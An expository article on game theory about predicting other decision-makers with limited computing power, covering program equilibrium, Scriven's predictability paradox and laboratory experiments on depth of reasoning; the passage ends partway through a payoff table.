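# Simulating other agents' decisions with limited computing power

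## What it takes to predict another decision-maker

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on the choices of others. Its players may be people, firms, states or computer programs. The classical theory mostly assumes that players can carry out any calculation the game requires, but real players cannot. Predicting what another player will do takes time and memory, and it requires a model of how that player reasons, which may be wrong. Researchers in economics, computer science, psychology and philosophy study how much a player with limited resources can gain by predicting others, and when it would do better not to try.

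### Running, deducing and extrapolating

Suppose a program sorts a list of a million numbers and then prints the word "yes", whatever the list. One way to predict the output is simulation, which means running an agent's decision process, or a copy of it, step by step. Simulation requires no insight into why the program does what it does, but it generally takes as much computing as the program itself uses. A person who reads the code may notice that the last line does not depend on the list and know the answer at once. This is abstract prediction, which uses a general fact about an agent without running its decision process. Someone who cannot see the code can still watch the program print the same word every day for a week and predict the same word for the next day. This is extrapolation, which takes little computing but fails if the program has a special instruction for the eighth day.

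An abstract prediction is only as reliable as the fact it is based on. In a podcast interview with Filan (*49*, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which programs could read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. Many of them searched the opponent's code for a particular word as a sign that it would cooperate. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words but did not cooperate.

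Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about how people predict each other's decisions. According to the "theory theory", people apply generalisations about beliefs, desires and behaviour, much as a physicist applies laws. In the simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal put forward in 1986, people imagine being in the other person's situation and note what they themselves would decide. Many philosophers now accept some mixture of the two.

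### Two games

A strategy is a player's plan for a game, and a payoff is what the player gets at the end. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, heads or tails, at the same moment. The matcher wins a penny from the other player when the coins agree and loses one when they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium. If the matcher's opponent shows heads with probability *p*, the matcher gains on average *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 by showing heads and 1 − 2*p* by showing tails. These are equal only when *p* is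 one half; otherwise, one side is better for the matcher. The same reasoning applies to the matcher's coin, so the only equilibrium is for both players to toss their coins. Tossing is a mixed strategy, one that picks among moves at random with set probabilities.

In matching pennies, no predictor, however powerful, can exploit a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin. But that player can't exploit a bad opponent either. Against someone who shows heads six times in ten, the coin-tosser still wins nothing on average, while a matcher who always showed heads would win an average of a fifth of a penny per round.

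Prediction has a different value in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and receive these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects scores 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so knowing the other's move doesn't change what a player does. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 1 when they could have had 3. A player needs to know whether the other's move depends on their own.

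When the same two players meet round after round, memory can create that dependence. Tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. A finite automaton can play it. This is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that chooses a move in each state and changes state after seeing the other's move. Tit for tat takes two states, and the machine starts in state 1:

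| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

The machine follows a fixed rule, without modelling the other player or predicting its moves. Against an opponent who always defects, it loses the first round 0 to 5 and draws every later round 1 to 1, so after a hundred rounds it has 99 points and the opponent has 104.

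### The regress of mutual prediction

Tit for tat considers only past moves, but a problem arises when two players each try to predict the other. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, described it in a 1935 article on perfect foresight. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), a post on the economist David Glasner's blog Uneasy Money, reprints the passage. Sherlock Holmes leaves London on the Dover train, which stops once on the way, with his enemy Moriarty after him. Holmes correctly expects Moriarty to take a faster train to catch him at Dover, so he gets off at the intermediate station. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and gone to that station instead. A Holmes who foresaw that would have stayed on to Dover, and this chain of predictions has no natural end.

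Economists describe such chains using level-*k* players, who best respond to opponents they assume reason one step less. A level-0 player does not reason about others. The number of nested steps a player carries out is that player's depth of reasoning. Suppose a level-0 Holmes rides to Dover. A level-1 Moriarty goes to Dover, a level-2 Holmes gets off early, a level-3 Moriarty waits at the early stop, and a level-4 Holmes rides to Dover, like the level-0 Holmes. Each level can be beaten by the next. Extra depth does not help by itself, because a level-3 Moriarty waits at the early stop while a level-0 Holmes rides past him to Dover.

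Morgenstern concluded that only an arbitrary decision, not an "act of knowledge", could break the chain, and that unlimited foresight and equilibrium were irreconcilable. Glasner replies that correct foresight is part of the definition of equilibrium, not a means of bringing it about. If Holmes and Moriarty must each make one definite choice, their game has no equilibrium, which is why neither can foresee correctly. The game is in effect matching pennies with Moriarty as the matcher, and it has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with set probabilities. Uneasy Money ties that solution to repeated encounters, which seems unnecessary, because Holmes can randomize a single choice by tossing a coin. Each man can then foresee the other's probabilities but not which station he will choose.

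Computer programs can also fall into a regress. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, studied a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. A natural strategy is to run the opponent's code, with one's own code as the input, and copy the result. If two programs that do this, A and B, play each other, A runs a copy of B, which runs a copy of A, and so on. Each copy waits for the next one to finish, so neither program ever outputs a move.

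Unlike Holmes's game, which has no consistent pair of definite moves, a game between two copying programs has two consistent outcomes, both cooperating and both defecting, but the programs never reach either. The regress also occurs only when both programs simulate each other. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that if one player submits the copying program first and the other then writes a reply, the second player's best reply is a program that cooperates, and both programs halt.

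### Stopping the regress

The crudest remedy is a step limit with a default move. The organiser of the game or the author of a program decides how long a simulation may run and which move counts when the time is up. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, allows for a rule under which a program that never halts counts as defecting. Under that rule, two programs that copy each other's moves both count as defecting. If each program instead counted nested calls and cooperated on reaching a limit, the innermost call would cooperate and every call above would copy it. The default move therefore determines the outcome, just as the level-0 move determines what every higher level does.

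If an opponent needs more steps than the limit allows, the simulator also has to fall back on its default. Filan took part in a tournament that disqualified any program that ran too long. Many entrants gave up on analysing the opponent's behaviour and instead checked its text for a string that by itself would mean cooperation.

Stopping at random removes the need for a fixed limit. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies of the program play each other, each call has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last call cooperates, and all the calls above it copy that move. The program resembles tit for tat, with the earlier rounds taking place inside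 the simulation. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 when ε is 0.01.

A small ε makes for long runs, and a large one invites exploitation. With the payoffs above, an opponent that always defects collects 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. That is 1 + 4ε on average, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation once ε exceeds one half. Opponents that defect only now and then force a stricter limit. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, its average payoff is

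1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*²,

and full cooperation (*q* = 1) is its best choice only if ε is at most one third. In the table that Oesterheld uses, where the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, ε can go up to two thirds.

The same method works in matching pennies. Each program shows heads with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other and best responds. As the chain of simulations gets longer, the programs' moves repeat in the same cycle of four as the levels of Holmes and Moriarty. The chain's length is random, so the moves are too. If ε is 0.01, each program shows heads between 50 and 51 percent of the time, close to the equilibrium of 50 percent.

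The regress returns when there are more than two players. If each program simulates two others, every simulation starts on average 2 − 2ε new ones, so for small ε their number grows without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by having each program randomly choose its simulation depth at the start. The program then controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so that programs of the same kind get a shallower depth than the one simulating them.

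The remaining option is to prove a fact about the opponent instead of running it. LaVictoire and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Provided the axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

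Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's search seems to depend on the result of the other's. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P is provable, the search will find the proof and FairBot will cooperate, which makes P true. The axioms suffice to prove this conditional from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate without either having run the other.

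A real program cannot finish an unlimited proof search, because it can never tell whether a proof doesn't exist or is just longer than those it has checked. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore give a finite version that checks all proofs up to some length *N*, and the two programs still cooperate if *N* is large enough. But the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with *N*, and the team concedes that even the finite versions might need intractably long computations.

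Neither simulation nor proof is better against every opponent. Filan objected that random stopping wastes computation on repeated calls between the programs, and wastes more the smaller ε is, while the computation needed for the proof does not depend on any such number. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could skip most of the calls. However, as Cooper and colleagues note, a large neural network may be so hard to interpret that nobody can prove anything about its output, even though it is still possible to run it. Oesterheld proved that the random-stopping program and FairBot cooperate with each other. Both have the weakness that they cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when they could get 5 by defecting.

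### What prediction costs, and who pays

The work of simulating another decision-maker can be measured by running time, and the work of deducing its choice by the length of the proof. For automata, the usual measure is the number of states, and there are theorems about how large a machine must be to outguess another. For people, the measure is depth of reasoning, which experimenters infer from choices in laboratory games. These measures can't be converted into one another. For example, playing tit for tat for a million rounds takes a long time but requires only two states.

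They also leave out the computation needed to find the strategy in the first place. An early solution to the prisoner's dilemma between programs was to cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to one's own and defect otherwise. Filan remarks that such a program does not calculate which action gives it the highest payoff, because its programmer worked that out and hard-coded the result. A coin is the extreme case, since it can carry out the equilibrium strategy of matching pennies but cannot derive anything. Mimicry here means producing the moves of a strategy without being able to derive them. Conversely, FairBot takes only a few lines to write down, but running it may be infeasible.

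Being fixed is also different from being opaque. A player is opaque if the other player cannot work out its next move, and readable otherwise. The coin-tosser is fixed and opaque, while a program that always cooperates is fixed and readable. FairBot is not fixed, because its move depends on a fact about the opponent, but an opponent with its code and enough computing power can read it. Opacity depends on the opponent, since a program too long for one opponent to simulate may be readable to another with a faster machine. Whether a player should want to be opaque depends on the game. In matching pennies, opacity is the only defence. But a player that hopes to gain by commitment, which means removing its own options in a way the other player can see before choosing, has to be readable, because a fixed rule gives the other player no reason to change its move if it cannot read the rule.

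## A predictor against someone who does the opposite

In matching pennies, tossing a coin protects a player from any predictor, but a matcher who guesses still wins half the time. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) described a strategy that seems to do better, in which a person works out what the predictor will conclude and then does something else. Scriven argued that nobody could predict such a person, however much they knew and however well they calculated.

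### Copying the prediction

Scriven started from predictions that fail because people learn of them. When an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record, the driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident, and may drive more carefully. An insurer who wanted only to be right could keep the prediction secret, but that wouldn't help if the driver could work it out without being told.

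Scriven's argument concerns a predictor and an avoider, who has at least two options and chooses rationally between them. The avoider must care more about surprising the predictor than about which option to take. Suppose that going left is worth 10 to the avoider and going right is worth 7, and that either is worth 4 more if the predictor did not expect it. The avoider then does better to go right if the predictor expects left (11 against 10), and to go left if the predictor expects right (14 against 7). The avoider must also know what information the predictor is using and be able to calculate what follows from it before choosing.

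The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the avoider will go left. The avoider has the same information, sees that the predictor expects left, and goes right, so the prediction is false. The same reasoning applies if the information implies that the avoider will go right. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or no prediction.

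Working out an answer and then reversing it doesn't help the predictor, because the avoider copies the whole calculation, including any reversals, and acts against the final answer. Lewis and Richardson rejected this strategy in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, although they disagreed with Scriven's conclusion. Telling the predictor that the avoider is contrary doesn't help either, because the avoider knows that the predictor knows it.

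If copying works, it is better than choosing at random. When an avoider picks at random among *n* options, the predictor guesses correctly one time in *n*, and the avoider then loses the value of the surprise, *u*. Copying therefore gains *u*/*n* on average, which is 2 in the example above.

### Who has time to finish

In their 1966 reply, David Lewis and Jane Richardson allowed that the predictor and the avoider could both have perfect knowledge and make no mistakes. They objected to the further assumption that both could do enough calculation. How much calculation the predictor needs depends on how much the avoider does, and vice versa.

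Scriven's argument assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations when each is working against the other. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it needed a faster computer. If the avoider does, it never learns which prediction to contradict. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it.

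An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose each party can copy one step of the other's calculation in one step, and then needs 10 more steps to read the result and respond to it. Each can take only a limited number of steps before the moment of choice.

| Avoider's limit | Predictor's limit | Predictor | Avoider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 | Finishes at step 1,010 | Needs 1,020 steps and runs out | Correct prediction |
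| 2,000 | 1,500 | Needs 1,520 steps and runs out | Finishes at step 1,510 | The predictor can only guess |
| 2,000 | 2,500 | Finishes at step 2,010 | Needs 2,020 steps and runs out | Correct prediction |

In the first row, the avoider is still copying when time runs out and has to choose something, say left. The predictor has followed all 1,000 steps, including this choice, so it predicts left. In the second row, the avoider reaches the end of the predictor's calculation and finds no prediction there. They can't both finish, because each would need to take at least 10 more steps than the other.

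Lewis and Richardson thought that ordinary language hides the problem. A predictor could in principle do enough calculation to predict any given avoider, and an avoider could in principle do enough to thwart any given predictor. People can easily mistake these two true statements for the claim that both could do enough against each other. Lewis and Richardson compared this to an arms race, in which each of two countries can build more weapons than the other has now, but they can't both have more.

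A shortcut would not help the predictor. Suppose the avoider has 1,000 steps, and the predictor knows some general fact about it that allows an abstract prediction in only 50. An avoider who knew the method could copy those 50 steps and use 10 more to do the opposite. The same goes for any method that takes 990 steps or fewer. Abstract prediction often takes much less computation than simulation, but to be correct about this avoider it would need more than 990 steps.

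Scriven might have replied that the avoider has no deadline and can wait until the predictor finishes or gives up, so no finite amount of calculation would be enough for the predictor. Lewis and Richardson answered that if the avoider can be unlimited, the predictor can be too. Each would keep calculating until the other had finished, so neither would ever stop, just as two programs that simulate each other never reach a move. Lewis and Richardson denied that an endless calculation is possible even in principle, and Scriven's own conditions give the avoider a deadline.

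Lewis and Richardson accepted the weaker conclusion, which still holds, that for every predictor there is some possible avoider it cannot predict. Scriven wanted a single avoider that no predictor could predict, but his argument doesn't provide one. The argument does show that two agents cannot both finish simulating each other and then act on the result, so one can succeed only if the other runs out of steps.

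### Devices that receive the prediction

Later philosophers changed the example so that speed no longer matters. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The predictor enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Such a counterpredictive device is easy to build. Even a predictor that knows everything about the wiring and has unlimited time must enter "red" or "green", and either answer will be wrong.

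People can behave like the box, and Scriven suggested an experiment to prove it. A predictor announces which way the subject will turn his head, left or right, and the subject turns it the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching the prediction that complete knowledge would have given, so the chance that none of ten guesses matches is 1 in 1,024. After ten rounds, a sceptic can't plausibly say that the subject defied only wrong guesses and could not have defied a prediction based on complete knowledge.

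Lewis and Richardson's reply does not apply to the box, which does no copying and is given the predictor's result. But the box does not support Scriven's claim that some predictions could not succeed even if kept secret, because it can only contradict a prediction that it receives. Scriven already knew that announced predictions could fail, and said that psychologists had rarely been naive enough to think otherwise.

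Ismael explains the predictor's failure partly by interference, meaning that the prediction helps cause what it predicts. To know what the box will do, the predictor has to know what it will itself predict, and as soon as it settles on an answer, it has a reason to change that answer. Interference hardly matters in forecasting tides, but it matters a great deal in elections and on the stock market, where people react to forecasts.

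She also argues that a perfect prediction would require knowing the state of the whole universe, which no predictor inside it could know. In Newtonian physics, a predictor could list every object it had found and still not know whether it had missed one whose force might change the outcome. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some of the events that will affect the box cannot yet have affected the predictor.

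Missing knowledge can't be the general explanation for the predictor's failure, as Dorst argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. The predictor might guess what it doesn't know. If it correctly guessed that its list was complete, its calculation should give the right answer, yet the box would still prove it wrong. Dorst also imagines a universe like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant might be able to inspect all of it.

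Dorst's own explanation is that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens. The predictor cannot have known the laws in advance, because its own failed prediction is part of what they summarise. He admits that this also seems to require that facts about the future do not exist yet. That is a lot to assume to explain a box with two lights, and it is hard to reconcile with relativity.

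Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, offer a simpler explanation. The statement "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you have heard this, you won't" contradicts itself without mentioning a perfect predictor or laws of nature. The story of the box contradicts itself in the same way, because it requires both a correct prediction and a device that makes that prediction incorrect. Dorst would like a deeper explanation of why the two cannot occur together, but he concedes that there may not be one.

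### Predictors inside and outside

An embedded predictor is part of the system it predicts, so other parts of the system can react to its prediction. An external predictor is outside the system and has no effect on it. Dorst credits Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers with stressing that the paradox depends on the prediction being a physical event.

Let 1 stand for red and 0 for green, *P* for the prediction that the embedded predictor enters into the box, and *A* for the light that flashes. The wiring ensures that *A* = 1 − *P*. The prediction is correct only if *A* = *P*, which would require *P* to be one half, but *P* can only be 0 or 1. An external predictor makes a separate forecast, *Q*, which never reaches the box, so the wiring doesn't prevent *Q* from matching *A*. For example, if the embedded predictor enters 0, the box flashes red, and the external predictor is right if *Q* is 1.

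Rummens (2022) points out in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that an embedded predictor can also work out the correct answer and store it in memory, even though revealing the answer would make it false. For example, a predictor whose program enters "green" whenever it finds no consistent answer can work out that it will enter "green" and that the box will then flash red. Whether a predictor is embedded therefore matters less than whether the avoider gets the prediction in time. The box is given the prediction, and Scriven's avoider gets it by copying the calculation.

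It is hard for a predictor to use a prediction and keep it secret. Rummens notes that acting on secret knowledge can lead the other person to discover it. Scriven had earlier advised that a predictor with secret information about an opponent should save it until it can make a very large gain, because using the information will put the opponent on guard.

The distinction also limits what we can conclude from the case about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Scriven concluded that determinism does not guarantee that everything is predictable, and he was right about embedded predictors that must reveal their predictions. But he did not claim to have refuted determinism, since he thought that an avoider's choice could be explained exactly afterwards. The box is a deterministic machine, and its wiring causes it to do something other than what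 was predicted.

### The comparison with Turing

Another explanation comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict the second program's own behaviour and then did the opposite, halting if the prediction was that it would run forever and running forever if the prediction was that it would halt, so the prediction would be wrong. A problem that no single program can answer correctly in every case is called undecidable.

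In a 2021 paper in *Erkenntnis*, Victor Gijsbers constructed a version of the paradox that depends on undecidability, and claimed that every version does. Rummens accepts the example but rejects the general claim, because in some clear cases anyone can work out what will happen. With the box, for example, it is enough to know what the predictor will enter.

In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, the engineer Alexandros Syrakos (2024) also objects that Turing's result concerns whether a program will ever halt, with no limit on how long it may run. One can find out what a program does in its first trillion steps by running it for that many steps. The paradox concerns a particular event at a known time, such as which light the box will flash in two minutes, so undecidability does not rule out predicting it.

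Ismael makes a related point against the physicist Seth Lloyd, who used Turing's result to explain why people can't know their own decisions in advance. Even someone with a fast and accurate simulation of their own decision-making could see its result and then decide to do something else, so a better method of calculation would not remove the difficulty.

These objections seem right, but Gijsbers's comparison is still useful. Turing's proof and Scriven's argument both construct something that takes a predictor's answer and does the opposite. This construction shows that no program can answer every question about halting when there is no time limit, but with a limit it shows only that a predictor must do more work than the avoider can copy, as in the step counts above. Undecidability matters in some repeated games, where some strategies have no computable best response, but Scriven's avoider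 makes a single choice by a deadline.

### People who do not mind being predicted

Scriven's argument also does not rule out most ordinary predictions. He granted that people acting on a compulsion, or out of rational benevolence, can remain predictable even when they know the prediction. Suppose that surprising the predictor in the earlier example is worth 2 instead of 4. Someone who learns that the predictor expects left then gets 10 by going left and 9 by going right, so they go left, as predicted.

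## How many steps ahead people reason about each other

Scriven, Lewis and Richardson argued about agents who never miscalculate. Experimenters have measured how far ordinary people, mostly students, reason about each other before choosing. Many seem to stop after one or two steps, but it is harder to find out why.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins a prize. Level-0 players might pick any number, so their guesses average 50. Players at each higher level guess two-thirds of the average guess one level below, so the guess at level *k* is 50 × (2/3)^*k*.

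| Level | Average expected from the others | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50 on average |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |

These figures leave out the small effect of a player's own guess on the average. In a group of 15, a level-1 player who accounted for it would guess 32.6.

The target can't be higher than 66.7, even if everyone guesses 100. If everyone realises this and guesses 66.7 or less, the target can't be higher than 44.4, and if everyone realises that too, it can't be higher than 29.6. Repeating this reasoning forever leaves only 0, and everyone guessing 0 is the game's equilibrium.

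In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 students in Bonn play the game for four rounds. In the first round, the 67 students who played the two-thirds version guessed 36.7 on average, with a median of 33. Many guesses were close to 33 or 22. Few were below 10, and nobody guessed 0.

Two-thirds of 36.7 is about 24.5, so a level-2 guess of 22.2 would have missed the target by only 2.3, compared with 8.8 for the level-1 guess and 9.7 for the level-3 guess. A player who followed the argument to its end and guessed 0 would have missed by 24.5, hardly better than someone who picked 50 without thinking. Players do best in this game by reasoning one step further than the others, and any steps beyond that make the guess worse.

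For the same reason, a guess doesn't show how far a player can reason. Someone who guesses 22 may be unable to get past the second step. But a mathematician who knows that 0 is the equilibrium would also guess 22 if she expected everyone else to guess 33.

### What people assume about an opponent

The psychologists Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang (2002), in *What Do You Think I Think You Think?*, used two-player games in which a player's move depends on how deep a reasoner the opponent seems to be. Play starts in cell A of a four-cell table. The first player can stop there or move to B, the second player can then stop at B or move to C, and the first player can finally stop at C or move to D. Each player gets the payoff in the cell where play stops. Here is an example with invented payoffs:

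| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Second player** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A myopic second player looks only at the next cell. At B, this player sees that 4 is more than 2 and moves to C. The first player then moves to D to get 2 instead of 1. Against a myopic opponent, the first player should therefore stop at A and take 3. A predictive opponent would foresee the move to D, which leaves the second player with only 1, and would stop at B. The first player should then leave A, because the game will end at B, where they get 4.

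Hedden and Zhang put participants in the first player's position and asked them to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. The opponent was really a computer program, either myopic or predictive. Most participants first assumed it was myopic. Those who faced a predictive program gradually came to expect predictive play, though not all did. The participants who adapted could reason the extra step from the start, but had not expected the opponent to do so.

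### When another step is worth taking

People may also stop reasoning because the next step doesn't seem worth the effort. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) describes a player who keeps reasoning as long as the value of the next step, *v*(*k*), is at least as high as its cost, *c*(*k*). The cost depends on the player's ability, while the value depends only on the game's payoffs.

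They illustrate the model with a game in which two players each announce a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who announces exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens. If both announce the same number, each gets 10 extra. A player who ignores the opponent would naturally say 20. The best response to 20 is 19, which pays 39 tokens when the bonus is 20, and the best response to 19 is 18. Each further step of reasoning lowers the announcement by one until it reaches 11. It stays there because matching an opponent's 11 pays 21 tokens, while announcing 20 pays only 20.

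Suppose each further step is worth 5 to a player, and the first four steps take effort equivalent to 1, 3, 6 and 10. The player takes two steps and can announce 18. If a larger bonus raises the value of a step to 8, the player takes a third step and can announce 17. However, a player who thinks the opponent will say 20 should announce 19 in both cases. In the model, the effort and value of each step determine how many steps a player can reason, and beliefs about the opponent determine how many of those steps the player uses.

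In Alaoui and Penta's model, players can also believe that an opponent is more sophisticated than they are, which the usual level-*k* account doesn't allow. They then choose the action that their own deepest reasoning leads to, since they can't work out what a deeper reasoner would do. For example, a player who has taken three steps announces 17 against any opponent who seems more sophisticated.

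To test the model, Alaoui and Penta gave each participant a label that the others would take as a sign of skill at such games. The label was the participant's field of study in one version and a high or low test score in another. Participants then played against people with the same label or a different one, and some treatments offered a larger bonus. In others, participants played against moves that people with the other label had made against each other, which changed what participants could expect those people to believe about whoever they were playing.

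Participants chose numbers that reflected more steps of reasoning when the bonus was larger and when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated. The opponent's label mattered more when the bonus was small. A single choice is a poor measure of ability, because the same people would have seemed to reason more or fewer steps ahead with a different bonus or opponent.

Nobody can observe how much effort a mental step takes, so the model can fit almost any single choice if one assumes the right amount of effort for each step. The experiment therefore tests the direction in which choices change. Alaoui and Penta claim only that people behave as if they had worked out whether further thinking was worthwhile, not that they actually do this calculation, which would itself take thought. In a separate exercise, they fitted a version of the model with one free parameter to one game from a well-known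 set of experiments by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, and found that it predicted behaviour in the other games well.

### Separating ability from belief

Asking people what they think others think could make them reason further than they otherwise would, so Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, designed a test that uses only people's choices. The test depends on the difference between being rational and being strategic. A rational player plays a best response to some belief about the others. A strategic player has some method for choosing, even a silly one, such as always picking a row that could pay 6 because 6 is a lucky number.

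Suppose Ann is rational and certain that Bob is rational, but not certain that he believes the same of her. Her rationality bound is then 2, because her certainty covers two statements about rationality. Her strategic bound is defined the same way, with "strategic" in place of "rational". Every rational player is strategic, so the strategic bound is at least as high as the rationality bound. If it is higher, Ann is capable of more levels of reasoning about other minds than her beliefs about rationality use, so her ability isn't what limits those beliefs.

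In their two-player example, Bob has these payoffs:

| Ann's move | Bob plays a | Bob plays b | Bob plays c | Bob plays d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| **b** | 14 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| **c** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| **d** | 18 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Bob plays the game twice, with the same payoffs for himself each time. In the first version, row a gives Ann a higher payoff than any other row, whatever Bob does. In the second, Ann's payoffs are rearranged so that row d is her best.

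If Bob is certain that Ann is rational, he plays b in the first version, for 16, and a in the second, for 18. If he thinks she has no method, he has no reason to expect her to behave differently in the two versions, so he makes the same move in both. But if he thinks there is a 0.8 probability that Ann is rational, and that she otherwise picks her lucky 6, his choice depends on where the 6 is. It is in row c in the first version and row a in the second. In the first version, he expects 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 15.2 from d, compared with 13.2 from b. In the second, his best move is still a.

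If Bob plays d and then a, he has evidently worked out how Ann's payoffs might affect her, but he isn't certain that she is rational. On Friedenberg and Kneeland's measure, he has a rationality bound of 1 and a strategic bound of 2.

The experiment extended this to four players in a ring, where each player's payoff depends on the move of the player before. Only the first player has a row that is best whatever the others do, so the fourth player has to reason through the other three players' choices. The experimenters recruited 295 undergraduates through University College London, and each played both versions in all four positions, without learning any results in between. They excluded 27 students who chose a row that was worse whatever the others did, and one whose choices fitted no strategic bound.

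Of the remaining 267 students, 159 (60 percent) had a strategic bound above their rationality bound. Half had a strategic bound of 4, the highest the experiment could detect, but about half had a rationality bound of only 1. The true share with a gap may be higher than 60 percent, because the method assigns each student the highest rationality bound and the lowest strategic bound that fit their choices.

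Mistakes could also produce moves that change between versions without matching the rational ones. Friedenberg and Kneeland checked this by rearranging only the first player's inferior rows in the game they gave to about half of the students. The other players' payoffs and the fully rational moves stayed the same, so mistakes should have been equally common in both games. In the second position, 28 percent of the students whose choices showed strategic reasoning played c and then a in one game, but only 1 percent in the other, which mistakes can't easily explain. In the third and fourth positions, the differences were too small to rule out chance, so the test is convincing for one step of reasoning about another person but less convincing for longer chains.

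Doubting the others' rationality also paid. Friedenberg and Kneeland calculated what each student would earn on average against the choices that the whole group had made:

| Strategic bound | Lower rationality bound | Equal rationality bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | £14.89 |
| 2 | £15.63 | £15.70 |
| 3 | £15.44 | £14.06 |
| 4 | £14.61 | £13.31 |

The 44 students who reasoned about rationality through all four positions would have earned the least, even less than the 39 who showed no sign of reasoning about others. As in the guessing game, people were worse off for following the argument further than the others did.

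Friedenberg and Kneeland also propose a model of what the doubters had in mind. In it, players think that another player is either rational or follows a rule of thumb, and that rows with higher best, worst or total payoffs are more likely to be played. The model fits 88 percent of the students. It leaves the exact probabilities open, which makes it easier to fit, but it still rules out about three-quarters of the possible strategies in the second position. Students with a strategic bound of at least 2 chose a ruled-out strategy 6 percent of the time in one game and 1 percent in the other.

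The method assumes that a student who thinks Ann chooses at whim expects her to choose the same way in each version. A student who expected her whims to differ between versions could change moves without reasoning about her payoffs. The 40 percent without a gap are also hard to interpret, since some may have reached the limit of their ability while others may have believed that everyone was rational.

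### Opponents whom people cannot model

All of these accounts allow a player some idea of what the opponent will do. But people may also believe that an opponent will choose sensibly without knowing what the sensible choice is. A weak chess player, for example, is often confident that a grandmaster's next move will be good but has no idea what it will be.

In Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022), *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, the economists looked for signs of this in how much people would pay to play two games. In the tables, the participant chooses a row and the opponent a column, and the participant's payoff in dollars comes first. The authors call this one the iterative-reasoning game:

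| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| **b** | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| **c** | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| **d** | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

The other is the dominance game:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
| **b** | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **c** | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

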